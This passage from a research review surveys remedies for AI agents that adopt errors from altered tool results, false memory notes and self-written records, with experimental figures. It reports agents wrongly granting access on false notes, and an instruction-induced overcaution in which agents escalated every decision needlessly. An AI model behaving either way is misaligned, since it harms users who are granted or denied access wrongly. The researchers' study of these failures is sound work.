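Fine-tuning on examples of how to resist errors made two of the three models adopt more errors. GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate rose by almost 10 points, and it also became less accurate with correct results. Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points. In a separate test on a smaller Gemma model, Yang and colleagues used *on-policy distillation*, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output. All three versions of the trained model adopted more errors and were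 less accurate with correct results.

The smallest of these changes mean little. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 68.8% of the errors here before any training, but 81.4% in the main experiment, which used the same questions and the same kind of error. Some unreported difference in the setup evidently changed the rate more than most of the training did. The training data consisted of factual questions with synthetic search results, and a larger or more varied set might work better.

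*Steering* changes a model's activations while it generates text. The probes described earlier could detect altered calculator results from the activations, so Yang and colleagues computed the average difference between activations for altered and correct results. They then added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model worked on 100 new problems.

At a mild strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong results and solved more problems, without losing accuracy when the results were correct. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B also adopted fewer wrong results, but their accuracy did not improve in the same way, which can happen when a model stops repeating the tool's number but doesn't find the right one. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even with correct results.

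### Better lessons from earlier runs

Agents that write lessons about their own failures often get the cause wrong. Dixit and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a program search the log of a failed household task for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating. The agent then saw these failures when it wrote its reflection.

With the new prompt, the agent named the right object in 86% of its reflections, compared with none of the original ones, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. But the new prompt also restated the task, which could by itself explain why the agent named the right object.

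A correct account of an error is of limited use to an agent that lacks the skill to fix it. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when it had no memory. The extra success came on a task where it had been following a search plan for a different room layout. For programming problems, the program supplied the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four problems before and after this change, but failed one that it had previously solved.

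Zhu, Qi and colleagues instead divided the work among three models. Two of them each attempt a task twice. The third compares the four runs and proposes lessons, and the first two then review each lesson separately. A lesson enters memory only if both approve it. This procedure reduced the share of self-confirmation traps to 5%.

Before review, 80% of the proposed lessons were correct. The two reviewers together rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons and kept 82% of the correct ones, so 96.5% of the lessons that reached memory were correct.

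The second reviewer was valuable because it made different mistakes from the first. Alone, one reviewer missed 40% of the incorrect lessons and the other missed 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same lesson about

$$0.40\times 0.32\approx 13\%$$

of the time, and the observed figure was 12%. By contrast, the five analysts who read the same feed of social media posts tended to make the same mistakes. Zhu, Qi and colleagues do not report how many lessons went into these percentages, so the close match could be partly luck.

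Better lessons also helped the agent complete more tasks. On retail customer-service tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 82.9% with lessons it had written alone and 88.6% with the full procedure. Without the review, success fell to 87.1%. When one model filled every role, it was between 86.6% and 87.1%, depending on the model. The full procedure also helped on new tasks in the same domains, raising average success from 76.4% without memory to 85.1%.

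Building this memory took 1.85 times as much text processing as having one agent write its own lessons. Later runs used 21% less than runs without memory, so building it could reduce total processing if the agent uses the lessons often enough.

### Why warnings on notes failed

Attaching a warning to each doubtful note would take much less work. Kwon tested this with the agent that uses a stored note about someone's clearance to decide on access requests. One version of the note was tagged as unverified. Another came with an instruction not to trust the note and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The table shows the range of results across five models.

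| How the note appeared | Wrongly granted access when the note was false | Escalated needlessly when the note was true |
|---|---|---|
| As a plain fact | 77% | 0% |
| With an "unverified" tag | 18–77% | 0–74% |
| With an instruction not to trust it | 0% | 100% |

Two of the models granted just as many requests with the tag as without it. The instruction prevented every wrong grant, but only because the agent stopped making decisions.

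No warning of this kind could have done much better, because the note was the agent's only evidence about the person's clearance and the same warning appeared on true and false notes. The warning therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether a note was true, so it could make the agent more cautious about all notes but couldn't help it tell which were true.

Kwon also argues that agents overlook a label placed beside a confident sentence, but take doubt more seriously when it is part of the claim, as in "Alice is probably an admin". This fits many of the results, but the boundary between the two isn't clear. In another of Kwon's tests, describing a note as recorded but never verified stopped nearly all wrong grants.

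A more useful change is to record any doubt the speaker expressed earlier in the process, when the memory program writes the note. Kwon instructed the model that extracts facts from conversations to do this. For hedged remarks, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. For confident, authoritative statements, the agent made no wrong grants and escalated nothing. The recorded doubt is informative because it appears on hearsay and not on firm statements. Recording doubt won't help when someone confidently states a falsehood.

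In Kwon's test, when the agent could compare the false note with an official staff directory, all three models made the right decision every time without escalating anything. They did so even when the prompt presented the note as plain fact. The directory was always correct, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if both sources were out of date.

### Settling a conflict before the agent reads it

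A program could also remove an outdated note before the agent sees it. Hu and Ramachandran compared this with leaving both the outdated and current values in the prompt, either unmarked or labeled with their sources and dates. The table gives the accuracy of the four small Qwen3 models.

| Model | Both values, unmarked | Both values, with source and date | Outdated value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
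| Qwen3 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Sources and dates were nearly enough for the two larger models to resolve the conflict, but the smaller ones needed the program to do it. The last column is a best case because the program always identified the outdated value correctly. In real use, a program would sometimes delete the wrong value, leaving the agent with no sign that there had been a conflict.

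In a related test, Hu and Ramachandran gave the models a rule to prefer the newest authoritative source. It had little effect and sometimes made them rely on the outdated note more. That isn't very surprising, since the outdated note had the later date and the rule gave conflicting guidance. Marking the current value as authoritative reduced reliance on the outdated note by 42 points for the 4B model and 33 for the 8B, but barely helped the two smaller models.

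### Protecting a memory store that keeps growing

Remedies can have quite different effects when an agent keeps adding its own answers to memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether several remedies prevent capture, in which most of the agent's memory becomes false.

A consistency check admits a new record only if it agrees with the majority of those already stored. When 10% of the store was false at the start, the check helped or made no difference for all five models. But when 90% was false, it admitted the falsehood and rejected the correction, and every model's store ended up about 99.3% false. Without the check, some of these stores had recovered because the model occasionally wrote the truth. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out that some real systems also consider other signals, such as how recent a record is, so their result may not apply to those systems.

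Marking where each record came from, which should in principle let an agent discount its own copies, did not reliably reduce copying or capture in stores of mostly false records. It did no harm in mostly true ones. The agent's own records were about as likely to be true as the records it had read, so knowing which ones it had written did little to help it judge which were true. An agent that ignored all its own copies would still have been left with the original nine false records and one true one.

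Marks can help if they are more common on true records than on false ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues expected the marks' effect to grow steadily as this link became stronger, but it did not in any of the five models. It is therefore unclear how strong the link has to be for marks to help.

True records from outside the loop helped more, provided that they arrived early. If a store holds $n$ records and a share $f$ of them is false, adding $R$ true records changes the false share to

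$$f\times\frac{n}{n+R}$$

Adding 15 true records to a store of 10 that is 90% false lowers the false share to 36%, so the agent retrieves and copies fewer false records. If the store already holds 145 records and 90% are false, adding the same 15 lowers the false share only to about 82%.

The experiment compared early, evenly spaced and late additions, with the number of true records held constant. The table shows how many runs ended in capture. Without any outside records, 47% of runs did.

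| True records added | Early | Evenly spaced | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five early records prevented more captures than 45 late ones. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so a single run shifts it by about 7 percentage points, but a larger test with 220 runs per schedule also found that 15 records prevented more captures when added early than when added late. The 45 late records failed partly because false records still outnumbered them. Adding 45 true records to a store of 115 that are almost all false leaves it about 71% false.

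### What the successful remedies share

Most of the remedies with large gains gave the agent evidence from outside the faulty channel. The staff directory, the unaltered table rows and the early true records all did this, and the second reviewer came close because it made different mistakes. The required status fields added no evidence about the answer, but they made the agent report what it could already tell about the tool's result. General advice to be careful did neither, and in most cases it had little effect or also made the agent reject good inputs.

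The agent must be able to use outside evidence, as the household tasks showed, and the evidence must be correct. In several of the strongest results, the researchers guaranteed this correctness by supplying a correct directory, removing the outdated value themselves or adding only true records. A developer would have to find an equally reliable source, and would need it before the agent had filled its memory with copies of an error.
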